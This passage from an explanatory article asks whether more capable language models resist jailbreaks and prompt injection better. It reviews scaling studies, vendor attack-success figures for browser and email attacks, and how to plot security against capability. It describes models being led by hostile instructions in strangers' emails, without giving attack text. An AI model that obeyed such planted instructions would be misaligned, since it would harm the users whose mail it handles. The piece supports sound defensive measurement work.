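Research from before these releases suggested that making a model larger does not by itself make it more secure. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on models of many sizes, mostly on classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to improve. Attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computing power,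 and their gains outpaced those from adversarial training. Extrapolating these trends suggested that defenders might gain the advantage at larger scales.

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, looked at the attacker's capability as well as the target's. They tested more than 500 pairs of models, with one trying to jailbreak the other. More capable models made better attackers, and success rates dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. What mattered was the gap:

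capability gap = attacker's capability − target's capability

If attackers and targets improve by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and the attack success rate should too. A developer therefore has to keep improving its models' security just to keep attacks from succeeding more often. An email assistant left unchanged for a year would become easier to attack as better attacking models appeared.

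Google's results partly fit this pattern. All the Flash attackers failed against the more capable Argon, but 3.8 Flash resisted attacks no better than 3.7 Flash. The link between capability and robustness was also weak in Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

The Claude results include a larger exception. In July, Anthropic described Fable 5 as its most capable generally available model, so it and its twin, Mythos 5, rank above Sonnet 5 in capability. Yet browser attacks worked about 32 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Sonnet 5. Evidently, two models released by the same company within months of each other can differ greatly in security for reasons other than capability. Training is the obvious candidate, but Anthropic has not published enough about it for outsiders to tell which part made the difference.

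Greater capability probably improves security when developers train models to use it for that purpose. A more capable model can better distinguish its user's instructions from those in a stranger's email, but only if it has been trained to treat them differently. Otherwise, its skill at following instructions can help the attacker.

### How to plot security beside capability

To show its managers whether security is keeping up, the email team can plot each release as a point, with a capability index on the horizontal axis and the attack success rate on the vertical axis. The vertical axis should be logarithmic, so that a fall from 30 to 3 percent takes up as much space as a fall from 3 to 0.3 percent. Each point needs its confidence interval. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so for a result such as 0 of 129 the team can draw an arrow pointing down from the upper bound of 2.3 percent.

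The team should connect two points only if both versions faced the same attacks, the same attacker and the same safeguards. When the test changes, a new line should begin, and any version that took both tests should appear on both lines. Claude's browser results would make three short lines. A single line through them would show a large spike at Opus 4.8 that is at least partly due to the change of test. A separate line for the product with safeguards would also help, since its results can stay flat while those for the model without them change a lot.

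A straight line on such a plot means that the success rate falls by the same proportion for each point of capability. Suppose three versions of the assistant score 40, 50 and 60 on the index, and attacks succeed 8, 4 and 2 percent of the time. The rate halves with every ten points:

success rate = 8 × 2^(−(index − 40)/10) percent

To judge whether that is fast enough, the team also has to account for exposure. If customers send the assistant three times as much hostile mail with every ten-point gain, the number of successful attacks rises by 50% even though the success rate halves. A plot of the success rate alone would slope downward even as customers' losses grew.

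Such a plot cannot show that capability caused the improvement. Each new version is usually more capable, but it also usually has more security training, newer safeguards and a developer who has read the latest attack reports. Any of these could lower the attack success rate. The plot would look the same if capability had no effect and training caused the whole improvement, or if capability made attacks easier and training more than offset that.

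Comparing only a few models makes the problem worse. Even if capability and security were unrelated, there would be a one in 24 chance that ranking four models by capability would also rank them by security. The choice of capability index also matters, because a model can improve at mathematics without getting better at recognizing a suspicious email.

A developer could test how capability affects security by taking models of several sizes, giving one copy of each the same security training, and leaving another copy without it. An attacker would then train against every copy before the final test. If the larger models resisted better only after security training, capability would be making that training more effective. If they resisted better in both groups, capability would be helping by itself. The developer would also need to repeat the training several times at each size, because two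 runs of the same training can produce models that differ in how easily attackers fool them.
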